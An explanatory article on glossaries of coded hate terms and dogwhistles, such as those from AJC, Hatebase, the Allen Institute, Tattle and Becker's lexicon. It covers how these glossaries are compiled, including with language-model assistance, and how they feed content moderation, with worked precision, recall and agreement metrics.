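# Community-compiled glossaries of coded hate terms and their use in automated content moderation

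## Coded hate terms and the glossaries that record them

A coded hate term is a word, phrase, number or symbol that expresses hatred of a group to people who know the code but looks harmless to others. For example, most English speakers take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly or well travelled, but a smaller audience takes it to mean "Jewish". Volunteers, advocacy groups and scholars compile glossaries that list these terms and explain each one. Journalists, teachers and researchers consult these glossaries, and so can the people who build or run social media moderation systems.

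A dogwhistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for the general audience and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a 2019 speech in which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, criticised a "cosmopolitan elite" and called for an end to "the cosmopolitan experiment". The paper adopts an account from the linguists Henderson and McCready, in which the speaker conveys both the content of the message and a persona, the identity the speaker signals, such as antisemitic or transphobic. The in-group picks up both and works out the coded meaning from the combination, while the out-group picks up only the content and takes it literally. If anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have intended only the literal meaning.

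The American Jewish Committee (AJC), an advocacy organisation, gives some of the history of the second meaning of "cosmopolitan" in its glossary entry *cosmopolitan elite*. Under Stalin, the Soviet state charged Jews with being "rootless cosmopolitans", then arrested and tortured them. Today, according to AJC, the far right uses "cosmopolitan elite" to accuse Jews and liberals of controlling America or of being disloyal to it. AJC also reproduces a Facebook post whose writer translates "elite cosmopolitan academics" as "Jews". Such direct evidence of a covert meaning is rare, because people who share a code have little reason to explain it.

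Deniability also makes coded terms harder for listeners to judge. Someone who calls a city cosmopolitan and means nothing more will offer the same defence as someone using the word as code, and will be telling the truth. In *Decoding Hate*, Matthias J. Becker, a linguist at New York University, asks what a statement means in its context and among its readers rather than what the writer intended, which is usually unknowable when the writer is anonymous (Becker, 2026). That seems the right standard for moderation too. A moderator can learn from a glossary that a term has a second meaning, but deciding whether a particular post uses that meaning is a separate step, known as disambiguation.

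### Slurs, altered spellings and protective codes

A slur is a word whose conventional use insults people for belonging to a group, so it needs no decoding. Wendy Melillo, Jeff Gill and Nathalie Japkowicz of American University contrasted slurs with coded terms in *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, published in The Conversation in 2026. The gunman who killed 11 worshippers at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had earlier posted on the social network Gab an old antisemitic slur that any reader would have recognised as an insult. "Globalist" is harder to recognise because it originally meant a person who wants policies planned in the interest of the whole world, but antisemites use it for Jews, whom they accuse of serving a world order instead of their own country. AJC marks the difference in its headings. Its entry for "control",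 an everyday word, explains when the word becomes antisemitic, while its entry for "Jew down", an insulting phrase for haggling, explains why the phrase is antisemitic.

Coded hate terms include dogwhistles, substitute names for groups, and coded numbers, emojis and symbols. The number 1488 combines a reference to a 14-word white supremacist slogan with a code for "Heil Hitler" (H is the eighth letter of the alphabet). Unlike a dogwhistle, it has no everyday meaning and is hidden only from readers who don't know the code. Some codes don't name a target. The Allen Institute for AI's *Glossary of Dogwhistles* has an entry for milk, which some white supremacists adopted as an emblem of racial purity; a milk bottle emoji in a profile signals only a white supremacist persona. Pictures can also carry coded meanings. *Decoding Hate* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, cites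 Indian press reports that right-wing accounts posted images of cauliflowers in March 2025, alluding to mass killings during the Bhagalpur riots of 1989.

Altered spellings are a different problem. When a writer disguises a few letters of a slur, human readers still recognize it, but software that compares strings of characters is likely to fail to detect it. Because the meaning has not changed, the altered spelling needs no explanation, and a compiler can list it under the existing entry along with plurals, hashtags and close variants. However, some substitutes begin as a way to evade filters and then become vocabulary. Mendelsohn and colleagues give the example of "Operation Google", in which white supremacists on the forum 4chan invented replacements for various slurs. Those replacements need a glossary because their connection with the original word is often arbitrary.

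People at risk also speak in code. Gay men in Britain used a slang called Polari when sex between men was still a crime, and social media users write "unalive" for suicide partly because they fear that a filter will hide a post asking for help. Such code resembles a dogwhistle in having an in-group, an out-group and a deniable surface meaning, but its purpose is protection, not hostility. A glossary compiler who searches for secretive language will therefore collect terms that aren't hateful. A single word can also have both malicious and harmless uses. The Allen Institute for AI's glossary lists "agender" as a term that some anti-transgender activists apply to themselves, and the entry includes a warning not to confuse this with the non-malicious use. Most people who use the word are describing their gender, so a filter built from the list without the warning would mostly flag their posts.

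### How a moderation system works

Platforms differ in the details and some skip steps, but an automated moderation system generally handles a post in this order.

1. The platform has a written rule, for example a ban on attacking people for their religion or ethnicity.
2. A detector examines the post. The simplest kind is a keyword filter, which looks for listed strings. A classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples and produces a score, often between 0 and 1, for how likely the post is to break the rule. A large language model can make a similar judgement from written instructions.
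3. The platform compares the score with a threshold that it has chosen in advance. At a threshold of 0.8, a post scoring 0.85 counts as flagged and a post scoring 0.75 does not.
4. The system takes an action. It may remove the post, show it to fewer people, attach a warning or put it in a queue for a person to look at.
5. A human reviewer decides the queued cases, together with posts that users have reported.
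6. The author of a post can appeal, and the platform then looks at the decision again.

According to the American University team, automated tools usually detect slurs and flag content, while people deal with irony, slang and other complex language. This arrangement can miss coded terms. If the detector gives "we must end the cosmopolitan experiment" a low score, no reviewer sees the sentence unless a user reports it.

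A glossary can be used at nearly every step. At the first step, it can inform the rule itself. Becker recounts that his earlier project documented the use of "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jew" and shared the evidence with Meta's policy team, and that Meta's July 2024 policy update then placed such uses under its most severe enforcement tier. This is Becker's own account of his influence, though the sequence is plausible. At the second step, developers can turn the listed terms into a keyword filter, use the examples to train a classifier, or add the explanations to a language model's instructions. A platform can also use a match to send a post to a human reviewer even when the score falls below the threshold. Reviewers can look up unfamiliar expressions, and in an appeal both sides can refer to a specific entry when they argue their case.

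Glossaries can also help people outside the platforms report coded posts. The 2026 edition of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's database includes a step-by-step guide to reporting posts on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, WhatsApp, YouTube and TikTok, with the forms for illegal content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Someone who has learned what a cauliflower picture alludes to can report it and explain the allusion. A reviewer who has thirty seconds and doesn't know about Bhagalpur would have trouble working it out alone.

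Finding a glossary term in a text does not show that it was used in its coded sense. Mendelsohn and colleagues searched speeches in the US Congress from 1920 to 2020 for the racist dogwhistles in their glossary, without trying to separate coded from literal uses. The share of speeches containing the terms began to rise in the civil rights era, kept rising into the 1990s and then stayed high. They say that this reproduces a pattern historians had already established and is not a new historical claim. String matching may be accurate enough to measure a trend over a century, provided that the errors do not themselves follow a trend, but it is not accurate enough to justify deleting one person's post.

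### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures describe how well a detector performs. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts, 50 of which use a coded hate term in its hateful sense, and a keyword filter flags 100 posts.

| | Hateful coded use | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that the detector rightly flagged: 30 out of 100, or 0.30. Recall is the share of items that it should have flagged and did flag: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, on a scale from 0 to 1:

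F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.30 × 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.40

F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the lower of the two. A filter that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.53, while the F1 is about 0.10. Plain accuracy is even more misleading when hateful posts are rare. A filter that never flagged anything would be right about 950 of the 1,000 posts, even though it would catch no hateful ones.

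In the example, adding more entries and surface forms to the glossary can recover some of the 20 missed posts, which raises recall but usually also produces more false alarms. The glossary's explanations can improve precision. If reviewers used them to clear 50 of the 70 wrongly flagged posts and kept all 30 correct ones, precision would rise from 0.30 to 0.60, and F1 would also reach 0.60.

F1 weights false positives and false negatives equally, but a platform may consider one worse than the other. A system that deletes posts without human review needs high precision, whereas one that only queues posts for review can tolerate more false positives to improve recall. Becker's research programme firmly favours precision. Its annotators do not count ambiguous statements as hateful, and Becker accepts the resulting undercount.

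### Who makes glossaries

Open volunteer projects have had the widest reach. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase*, launched in March 2013 to help researchers detect the early stages of genocide, let users classify hateful terms and record where they had come across them. Its makers advertised data across more than 95 languages and 175 countries, and retired it in 2022. Wiktionary, the volunteer-written dictionary, includes slurs and coded terms among its ordinary entries and labels them as derogatory or offensive. RationalWiki, a wiki with a sceptical and often mocking style, has an "Alt-right glossary", a "Code word" page and a "TERF glossary", which covers the language of feminists who exclude transgender women.

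Advocacy groups write for the public, from the perspective of the people under attack. AJC's Translate Hate lists 59 terms and themes, and AJC (2023) says that reporters, police, officials and educators have used, cited and downloaded it millions of times since it came out in 2019. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), another American Jewish organisation, had a much larger Glossary of Extremism and Hate, which it took down in 2025. The glossary had over 1,000 terms, according to Jewish Insider (2025), and covered people and organisations as well as expressions. The ADL cautioned in the glossary's introduction, quoted in JTA's *ADL deletes glossary of extremism and hate amid flurry of right-wing criticism* (2025), that inclusion did not imply illegal or violent conduct, only views that the ADL judged extreme. The ADL also publishes explainers such as *Coded Hate*, on innocuous-looking phrases,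 symbols and numbers.

Civic technology groups build both glossaries and the tools that use them. Tattle, in India, has worked with activists and researchers with first-hand knowledge of online abuse to collect abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Its browser extension, Uli, uses the list to hide slurs from its users.

Scholars tend to document more about each item. The Allen Institute for AI's glossary, which Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled, contains 340 English dogwhistles with over 1,000 surface forms, mostly from the United States. The Decoding Antisemitism Lexicon, which Becker and three co-editors published in 2024 as the open-access book *Decoding Antisemitism*, is organised by concept, whereas most glossaries are organised by word. Becker counts 40 concepts. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Matthias J. Becker on the Launch of Digital Hate Review*, he explained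 that the lexicon grew out of more than 300,000 annotated comments in English, French and German. The rationale for organising it by concept is that vocabulary changes within months while the underlying ideas stay fairly stable. Concepts are harder to use in automated moderation, however, because a developer can match a word directly but has to train or instruct a model to recognise a concept.

These four groups borrow from one another a good deal. Mendelsohn and colleagues drew on the RationalWiki pages, and the American University team added 24 terms of its own to 46 from AJC's glossary. UC Irvine's *Study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) describes another research team that combined its own list of implicit antisemitic expressions with a hate speech dictionary and an ADL database. So a term that appears in three glossaries may have been judged hateful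 only once and then copied into the other two.

Two projects from 2026 use the name Decoding Hate. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a think tank in Washington, publishes a database called Decoding Hate, which covers slogans, conspiracy theories and harmful narratives as well as coded terms and slurs. Its endnotes deal largely with anti-Muslim language in India, such as "love jihad", the conspiracy theory that Muslim men court Hindu women to convert them. The Decoding Hate Glossary comes from Becker's programme at New York University's Center for the Study of Antisemitism. In 2026, Becker described the glossary as being in final preparation, with interactive online publication to follow. The programme studies antisemitism, anti-Black racism, anti-Asian racism and misogyny, and plans to study anti-Muslim racism next.

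## What a glossary entry has to record

Developers and moderators use a glossary entry for several different decisions, and each decision needs its own piece of information. Mendelsohn and colleagues illustrate their format with the entry for "sex-based rights". On the website of the Allen Institute for AI, it has these fields:

| Field | Entry for "sex-based rights" |
|---|---|
| Surface forms | sex-based rights; women's sex-based rights |
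| In-group meaning | Trans people threaten women's rights |
| Persona | Transphobic |
| Type | Concept (values) |
| Register | Formal/offline |
| Explanation and source | An argument that the phrase is a deniable slogan, from a Medium post by David Allsopp |
| Example and context | A tweet by the novelist J.K. Rowling, 28 June 2020, criticising leftists who want women to give up these rights |

### What each field is for

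A keyword filter depends on the surface forms, and it misses plurals and hashtags if the compiler lists too few. The field can also be too broad, because Mendelsohn and colleagues include closely related terms as well as variants. The entry for "school choice", which the glossary treats as code for racial segregation in schools, also lists "education reform", which would match many posts about exams and teacher pay. An antisemitic number code has the surface forms 109 and 110, which also appear in street addresses. Developers have to decide which forms to load one by one, and the format doesn't help them choose.

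Reviewers need the in-group meaning to work out which rule a post might break. A meaning such as "trans people threaten women's rights" is a claim about a group, which one platform may ban and another allow. Without this field, a reviewer would know that the phrase was suspect but would have nothing to compare with the rule. The reviewer can also replace the term with its coded meaning and see whether the sentence still makes sense. Replacing "cosmopolitan" with "Jewish" in "the cosmopolitan elite controls the banks" produces a familiar accusation, but in "Trieste is a cosmopolitan port" it produces something the writer almost certainly didn't mean. When the coded meaning doesn't fit, the reviewer has a good reason to leave the post alone. Even when it does fit, the writer may have meant the term literally.

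A platform can use the persona to send a match to the right specialist. However, the persona describes the speaker and may not identify the target, whom hate speech rules protect. "Transphobic" makes the target obvious, but "white supremacist" does not. The glossary assigns "white supremacist" to "A Leppo", a code name for libertarians, whom such rules rarely cover. Some personas have nothing to do with hate. "Send me" echoes a verse in Isaiah and signals that the speaker is an Evangelical Christian; the glossary's example is Bill Clinton's 2004 speech endorsing John Kerry. A developer who loaded the whole glossary into a hate speech filter would include that phrase.

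A term's register helps a platform decide how cautiously to treat a match. Formal/offline terms began offline or are likely to appear in statements by mainstream politicians, so automatically deleting every match would remove a lot of ordinary political speech. Informal/online terms began on the internet and are unlikely to appear in political speeches. The label describes the term, not the post containing it. For example, "sex-based rights" is labeled formal/offline, but the example in its entry is a tweet. A social network that ignored formal terms because its users write informally would miss that tweet.

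The explanation and its source matter most in an appeal. Allsopp argues that in a country with equality law, rights cannot depend on sex, so the phrase must have some other purpose. Many people who use the phrase would reject that argument, but it gives them more to answer than a label would. The source is still a single blog post by an opponent of the phrase. The website's version of the explanation also refers to British law, but the shortened version in the paper does not, so a reader in another country might not realise that the legal point is local.

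The example, date and speaker let reviewers compare a new post with an earlier use and see how old the evidence is. Mendelsohn and colleagues prefer examples from public figures or anonymous accounts, to protect privacy. Some examples are ambiguous. The one for "absent fathers", which the glossary decodes as "Black men are irresponsible", comes from a 2015 radio interview in which Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky mentioned a "lack of fathers" and added that the problem crossed racial boundaries. Readers will disagree about whether Paul meant that addition or included it for deniability.

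The format has no field for the ordinary meaning. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that most of their terms have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones, and give "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as examples. Some terms come from the targeted group. Antisemites, for example, have adopted "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew, as a signal to one another. Compilers sometimes put a warning in the explanation, as they did for "agender", but a program may not find one there.

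### Terms that signal and terms that add a message

The type field records whether a dogwhistle only signals the speaker's persona or also changes what the message implies. Henderson and McCready drew this distinction, and Mendelsohn and colleagues kept it and added subtypes.

| What the term does | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only signals a persona | Symbol | "1290", the year England expelled its Jews |
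| | Self-reference | "adult human female", a self-description that implies trans women are not women |
| | Shared culture | "send me", for Evangelical Christians |
| Adds a concept | Policy | "school choice", for segregated schools |
| | Value | "sex-based rights" |
| | Humour | "AFAB trans woman" (AFAB means assigned female at birth), a joke at the expense of trans identities |
| | Other | "New World Order", an antisemitic conspiracy theory that does not name Jews |
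| Stands for a target group | Stereotype-based label | "cosmopolitan", for Jewish |
| | Stereotype-based descriptor | "inner-city", for Black |
| | Arbitrary or phonetic label | "A Leppo", for libertarian |
| | Bogeyman | "George Soros", for Jews in general |

A term's type can help a reviewer find the right evidence. If the term stands for a group, the reviewer can substitute the group's name and reread the sentence. If it adds a concept, no single word can replace it, so the reviewer has to follow the argument of the whole post. If it only signals a persona, the post may contain no attack, so the reviewer would have to look at the author's profile and other posts, if the platform's rules allow this.

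A term's type does not measure its harm. The glossary classes RWDS, short for "right wing death squads", as a persona signal, although the in-group meaning in the same entry includes killing all opponents. It also classes "adult human female" as a persona signal, although that phrase implies something about other people too. A moderator who assumed that persona signals carry no message would misread both terms.

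### Fields that other projects chose

Hatebase recorded where and in what language people used a term. The Sentinel Project (2019) illustrated why with "broad", a dated English slur for a woman that is also the Breton word for "nation". Because of such clashes, Hatebase had kept part of its vocabulary out of automated analysis. To resolve them, it detected the language of each text and checked whether the term was relevant in that region, with every valid sighting strengthening the link between term and region. But language detection was generally accurate only above about 50 characters, and many social media posts are shorter. The regional method could also reinforce itself, since sightings would accumulate more easily in places that already had many confirmed ones.

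Global Voices' *Say What?!* (2013) describes how Hatebase users uploaded sightings, or reports of a term in use, separately from the vocabulary. This lets one definition have hundreds of dated uses attached to it, whereas the Allen Institute's format requires only one example. According to Hatebase, companies could also use the regional data to choose terms based on where their users lived. Hatebase's *How It Works* lists nationality, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual discrimination, disability and class as the basis of the vocabulary. These categories are closer to a platform's list of protected groups than personas are.

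*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) describes Tattle's list of more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. For each slur, contributors record how severe it is, whether people use it casually and what makes it problematic. They also assign categories, including caste, religion, class, political affiliation and body shaming. A platform could use severity to choose between a warning and a removal, and reviewers who see a note on casual use know to expect the word in banter between friends. Choosing categories takes local knowledge, since a compiler who started from American race relations might not think to include caste.

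A severity rating works better for slurs than for dogwhistles. A slur is usually at least somewhat insulting wherever it appears, but the severity of "cosmopolitan" depends entirely on context. The word is harmless in a hotel review and serious in a post accusing Jews of treason.

*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap in the Allen Institute's format. Its vocabularies, built from Wiktionary, contain 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries. Each entry has only four fields: the term, a description of all its meanings, the identity characteristic it targets and a link to the source. One example is the Greek word for "sister", which can also mean "nun" or be an insult for gay men. When the software finds a listed term in a text, it passes the text and the description to a language model, which decides whether the author used the offensive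 meaning. If the description gave only that meaning, the model would have to rely on its training for the others.

Liartis and colleagues include only terms that are derogatory in themselves in at least one sense, which would exclude "school choice". But their description field would also suit coded terms, since it could record the harmless literal meaning that most of them have.

### Describing concepts instead of words

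The Decoding Antisemitism Lexicon has chapters on concepts such as greed and disloyalty instead of entries for words. In the introduction, Becker and his co-editors count 46 concepts, but the book has 40 concept chapters, and Becker later counted 40 as well. Five of these chapters cover speech acts such as threats and curses.

A chapter begins with the history of the concept and a short list of features, any one of which is normally enough to identify it. It then gives comments, mostly real ones from the web, and explains how the analyst got from the wording to the concept. It ends with statements that are not antisemitic, or not provably so, and a list of related concepts. The harmless and doubtful statements give a reviewer worked examples of posts to leave alone, which the Allen Institute's entries lack.

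The main advantage of a concept is that it can cover sentences with no coded word in them. The editors give the example of the rhetorical question "who is holding his hand out again?", which in a German context can accuse Jews of exploiting the Holocaust for money. Adding "hand" to a word list would be useless, but a reviewer who knows the concept can recognise the accusation here and in later wordings.

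A keyword filter takes less computing power than a model that interprets the text, and its decisions are easier to check because anyone can see which string triggered it. But with such a model, developers no longer have to convert a concept into a word list. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) gave language models a written codebook as standing instructions, after revising the prompt to reduce common errors. The best model reached an F1 of 0.83.

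Concepts also commit a platform to a definition. The Lexicon builds on the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, and it includes the description of Israel as an apartheid state. The editors acknowledge this is disputed and say readers who disagree can still use the other chapters, since each stands on its own. A platform could also use only the chapters it agrees with, but it would have to make that choice openly.

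A glossary can combine words and concepts. AJC (2021) explains that its glossary of terms and themes also contains the Alliance's definition, so that readers can recognise expressions that nobody has listed yet. For a moderation system, the most practical entry is probably a word linked to a concept. The filter searches for the word, and the reviewer or language model uses the concept to judge the post. When people stop using the word, the compiler can retire it without losing the explanation of the concept.

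### The problem with yes-or-no inclusion

Mendelsohn and colleagues admit that they treat dogwhistles as a "static binary", in which a term is either in the glossary or not. They cite two dimensions from Lee and Kosse (2020), the size of the in-group and how conventional the coded use has become, and suggest two more, out-group awareness and the risk a speaker runs if the audience recognises the code.

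Hatebase also had a yes-or-no test. In *What qualifies as hate speech?*, it told undecided contributors to ask whether a term refers to a specific group, whether someone could use it maliciously, whether third-party sources support it, and whether finding it in a random tweet could be meaningful. The last question is useful for a filter because "1488" passes easily and "bankers" surely fails. But excluding "bankers" would also lose the explanation of its antisemitic use, which a reviewer might need.

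Suppose that in one week 100 posts contain "1488", 90 of them in its hateful sense, and 10,000 posts contain "school choice", 50 of them as code for segregation. A filter that treats the two terms alike flags 10,100 posts, of which 140 are coded uses, so its precision is about 0.014. Dropping "school choice" raises precision to 0.90 but misses 50 of the 140 coded posts. A platform that knew how often each term is used as code could keep both entries, sending every "1488" post to a reviewer and checking "school choice" posts only when something else in the thread supports the coded reading. Becker's annotators treat the "OK" hand gesture this way, reading it as approval unless the surrounding text is full of white nationalist vocabulary or explicitly refers to the coded meaning.

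How coded a term is can also change over time. During the 1988 presidential campaign, a group supporting George Bush ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder. Critics soon called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that members of Congress who mentioned Horton in 1988 were extremely conservative, but that those who mentioned him soon afterwards were more liberal. They conclude that the name had stopped working as a dogwhistle. The Allen Institute's glossary includes a phrase that is barely coded, "abolish birthright citizenship", and its entry quotes a source that calls the phrase "less dog whistle and more tuba".

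Replacing yes or no with scores would not solve the problem if compilers had to guess the scores. Outsiders can hardly measure the size of a secretive in-group, but the share of a term's uses that are coded is easier to estimate. A compiler can sample posts from one platform over a stated period, ask several trained readers to classify them, and record the result and how often the readers disagreed. The figure will apply only to that platform and period, but a moderation team can act on it. The disagreement is worth publishing too. Becker's programme labels a concept as contested when trained annotators persistently disagree about it.

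### A minimum entry

The fields below combine these designs and are not an established standard. The right-hand column shows how a compiler might fill them in for "cosmopolitan elite".

| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Term and surface forms, with a warning on any ambiguous form | cosmopolitan elite; cosmopolitan elites |
| Language and region | English; United States |
| Coded meaning | Jews, as a powerful and disloyal group |
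| Ordinary meaning, including any harmless use by the targeted group | Wealthy or influential people with international lives |
| Target, and persona if different | Jews; antisemitic |
| Type and related concept | Stereotype-based label; disloyalty |
| Explanation with source | The Soviet campaign against "rootless cosmopolitans", with a link to a history of it |
| Dated examples of coded and ordinary use | A post that equates the phrase with Jews; a magazine article about frequent flyers |
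| Share of coded uses, with platform, period and reader disagreement | Unknown until someone takes a sample |
| Status and date of last check | Active, contested or retired; date |

Register and severity are optional. A dated sample is more useful than a choice between two labels for recording where a term appears, and the severity of most coded terms depends on the post. A project that collects slurs, as Tattle does, still has good reason to record severity. If a term has an ordinary meaning, the entry should always include it, because without it reviewers and language models have nothing to weigh the coded meaning against.

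## Collecting entries and checking them

Before adding an entry to a glossary, someone has to decide that the term belongs there and that its explanation is right. Hatebase let anyone propose a term, while Tattle invited people who already dealt with online abuse. Two projects published in 2026 used a language model for part of the work.

### Open submission and published sources

Raashi Saxena, then Hatebase's global coordinator, told the Internet Health Report (2022) that contributors didn't have to be experts. Besides classifying a term, they could add a citation, a note on its origin and a rating of how offensive it was.

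Besides its four-question test, Hatebase required a term to be in common use. An anonymous definition in Urban Dictionary, where anyone can explain slang, was not enough, and neither was hearing a word once in a television drama. Hatebase's *What's a valid citation?* asked for authoritative sources. It accepted a blog post from a trusted source but not a link to a Twitter search, and encouraged contributors to add at least one source that the public had not written. These rules suit established slurs better than new codes. If only insiders know a code, no authoritative source will have explained it, so a contributor would have to wait until an outsider explained it.

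Users could also log sightings. Hatebase's *What does it mean to have "overheard" hate speech* recommended counting a term that someone said in the user's presence or on live radio, but not one spoken by a character in a film. Software collected further sightings from Twitter. According to The Sentinel Project's *Meet Hatebrain* (2013), each sighting needed a time and a place. Twitter supplied the time of every tweet, but few Twitter users shared their location.

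The Sentinel Project's *Hate in Every Language* (2018) counted over 650,000 sightings of more than 1,100 terms. Counts like these show that people use the words, but don't confirm that the words have a coded meaning.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled the Allen Institute for AI's glossary from published sources. They began with academic papers, but these tend to discuss the same few examples, so they added blogs, press coverage of campaign speeches and articles explaining the slang of hateful forums. They also found wikis that listed many more terms. They took each persona label from the explanation in the source, so any bias in the source carries over into the glossary. The public can propose new entries and examples through an online form.

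### Working with people who face the abuse

Tattle's list grew out of a project to build a browser tool against gendered abuse. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers in South Asia between July and October 2021. The team collected slurs and offensive phrases from this group and used them to search for abusive tweets. Some activists suggested treating Indian English as a separate language, because its speakers mix in words from other Indian languages.

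Tattle kept expanding the list after that project ended. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, whose lead author followed the organisation's work from April to December 2024, describe weekly one-hour online sessions held that April with 8 to 10 contributors from four feminist media organisations. Contributors first talked in small groups, then added slurs to a shared spreadsheet and annotated them together. The list held more than 650 entries at the time of the fieldwork, including those from earlier rounds.

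The contributors also changed the form they were filling in by suggesting "profession" as an additional category, pointing out that several sexualised slurs demean sex work as an occupation. Someone checking finished entries against a fixed form would probably have missed this. However, the result depends on who is invited to contribute. People from four feminist media organisations are likely to know a lot about abuse of women but less about, for example, abuse of migrant workers.

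### Using a language model to build a list

Liartis and colleagues built their vocabularies from Wiktionary because they found no open alternative that was large enough, especially for Greek. Wiktionary's editors label words as derogatory, offensive or vulgar, so a program could gather the candidates.

1. A program downloaded the pages that carried one of these labels. Wiktionary has no consistent layout for definitions, so the program looked for headings that name a part of speech and copied the lists beneath them.
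2. The team removed general insults, which are not aimed at a social group, and other terms that were not derogatory towards a group in themselves. People did this by hand for Greek. For English and French, the team gave each term and its definitions to Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asked whether the term could constitute hate speech under the United Nations' definition.
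3. They recorded which identity characteristics each term targets, such as religion or disability, again by hand for Greek and with Claude for the other two languages.
4. In all three languages, Claude merged Wiktionary's definitions into one description of the term's meanings, with an emphasis on when and why people use it offensively.
5. Two legal professionals who work on hate speech and discrimination reviewed the results and corrected them where necessary. They read every Greek entry but only 10% of the English and French ones.

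| Language | Candidates | Entries kept | Share kept | Entries reviewed in step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,310 | 3,904 | 35% | about 390 |
| French | 3,749 | 1,644 | 44% | about 164 |
| Greek | 965 | 288 | 30% | 288 |

The legal reviewers found over 90% of the sampled results satisfactory, and most of the others needed only minor corrections. If the rest of the vocabulary is equally good, up to 350 unreviewed English entries and 150 unreviewed French ones still need correcting. A sample of finished entries also can't reveal terms the model wrongly rejected, and filtering removed about 9,500 English and French candidates. A compiler who copies this method should also sample the rejected terms.

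Liartis and colleagues noticed that Claude's descriptions often treated reclaimed uses of slurs as derogatory. Claude worked from Wiktionary's definitions, and Wiktionary is sometimes slow to record that members of a targeted group have reclaimed a slur and now use it without hostility. The team corrected these errors where they could, but people from the targeted groups would be better placed than lawyers to spot them.

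Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, used a model to suggest terms rather than remove them. They wanted to find YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria that refer to gender in any way, so their word lists include supportive and neutral expressions as well as slurs. They used earlier datasets to help draw up seed lists, and in November 2025 asked Grok 4, a language model from xAI, to expand them. They told the model to be expansive and supply 100 candidates, and made separate follow-up requests for individual languages.

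One of the researchers then removed duplicates and irrelevant terms. After that, three reviewers with knowledge of each country checked whether people there actively used each term, whether it was ambiguous without context, and whether its translation and language label were right. They also proposed missing words. The final lists had 1,530 entries: 778 for India, 386 for Nigeria and 366 for Kenya.

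Only about half of these entries (776) appeared in the YouTube comments the team had collected. The share was 64% for India and about 37% for each of the other two countries. The Indian collection was about twenty times larger, which gave rare words more chance to appear, but the Nigerian collection still had 80 million comments. A term missing from all of them may be rare, usually spelled differently or used on another platform. The model may also have made it up and the reviewers let it through. Searching for each entry in real text takes little effort, and anyone who takes suggestions from a model should do it before publishing the list.

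### What a check can establish

A compiler who describes a glossary as validated may mean that they searched for the terms and found people using them, or that they compared the explanations with the source and found them copied correctly. Neither check proves that the coded meanings are right.

Mendelsohn and colleagues say they are outsiders to nearly all the groups whose terms they list, and have an adversarial relationship with many of them. Ideally, members of those groups would check the entries, but confirming a code would make it less useful to the group, and members who did answer might lie. UCLA's *Contested Glossary*, which collects definitions of words such as "antisemitism" and "ableism", also has very few definitions of ideologies from their supporters. Its compilers attribute this to efforts to remove hate groups' websites.

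Compilers have to infer what coded terms mean from outside the communities that use them. The best evidence is an insider explaining the code in public, like the Facebook user who translated "elite cosmopolitan academics" as "Jews". It is also good evidence when the same writers make the same accusation using sometimes the coded term and sometimes the group's name.

The politics of the people who use a term is weaker evidence that the term is coded. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that in the US Congress, "property rights" became increasingly associated with conservative speakers from the 1960s, while "welfare reform" showed no such shift until the 1990s. They suggest that the two phrases became dogwhistles at different times. But the same pattern would appear if conservatives had simply become more interested in property law and then in welfare policy.

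People targeted by a coded term can say what harm it does, and often what it means, because they have seen what accompanies it. But they can't always tell whether a particular stranger is using the term in its coded sense, and they sometimes disagree with one another.

Wiki editors may have strong political views. The title of RationalWiki's "TERF glossary" is itself partisan, since many of the people it describes consider "TERF" an insult. An editor who dislikes a group may still be right about its vocabulary, and may know it better than a neutral observer who has never read the group's forums. But a compiler should look for a second source based on independent research. Wiktionary's volunteers also affect which terms are collected, because a program that searches by label will miss any term that none of them has labelled derogatory. This is especially likely with a coded term whose dictionary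 definition is harmless.

### Agreement between reviewers

Compilers who can't ask insiders can at least ask several outsiders and compare their answers. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each assess 100 candidate terms for inclusion. They both accept 70, both reject 10 and disagree about 20. They agree on 80% of the terms, but because each accepts most of them, chance alone would produce disagreement on only about 32%. Alpha is 1 − 0.20 / 0.32, or about 0.38.

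None of the accounts of these five projects gives such a figure for the entries themselves. Mendelsohn and colleagues do not report agreement between reviewers, and Hatebase's instructions to contributors don't ask for a second opinion. The teams behind the other three projects did measure agreement, but on posts. Liartis and colleagues had three people label each of their 1,600 test texts. The scores from India, Kenya and Nigeria show how much the results can vary:

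| Study | Question | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, tweets | Is this gendered abuse if aimed at a person of a marginalised gender? | English 0.26, Hindi 0.31, Tamil 0.41 |
| | Is it explicit or aggressive? | English 0.35, Hindi 0.50, Tamil 0.72 |
| Koch and colleagues, YouTube comments | Does it refer to gender? | India 0.80, Kenya 0.79, Nigeria 0.54 |
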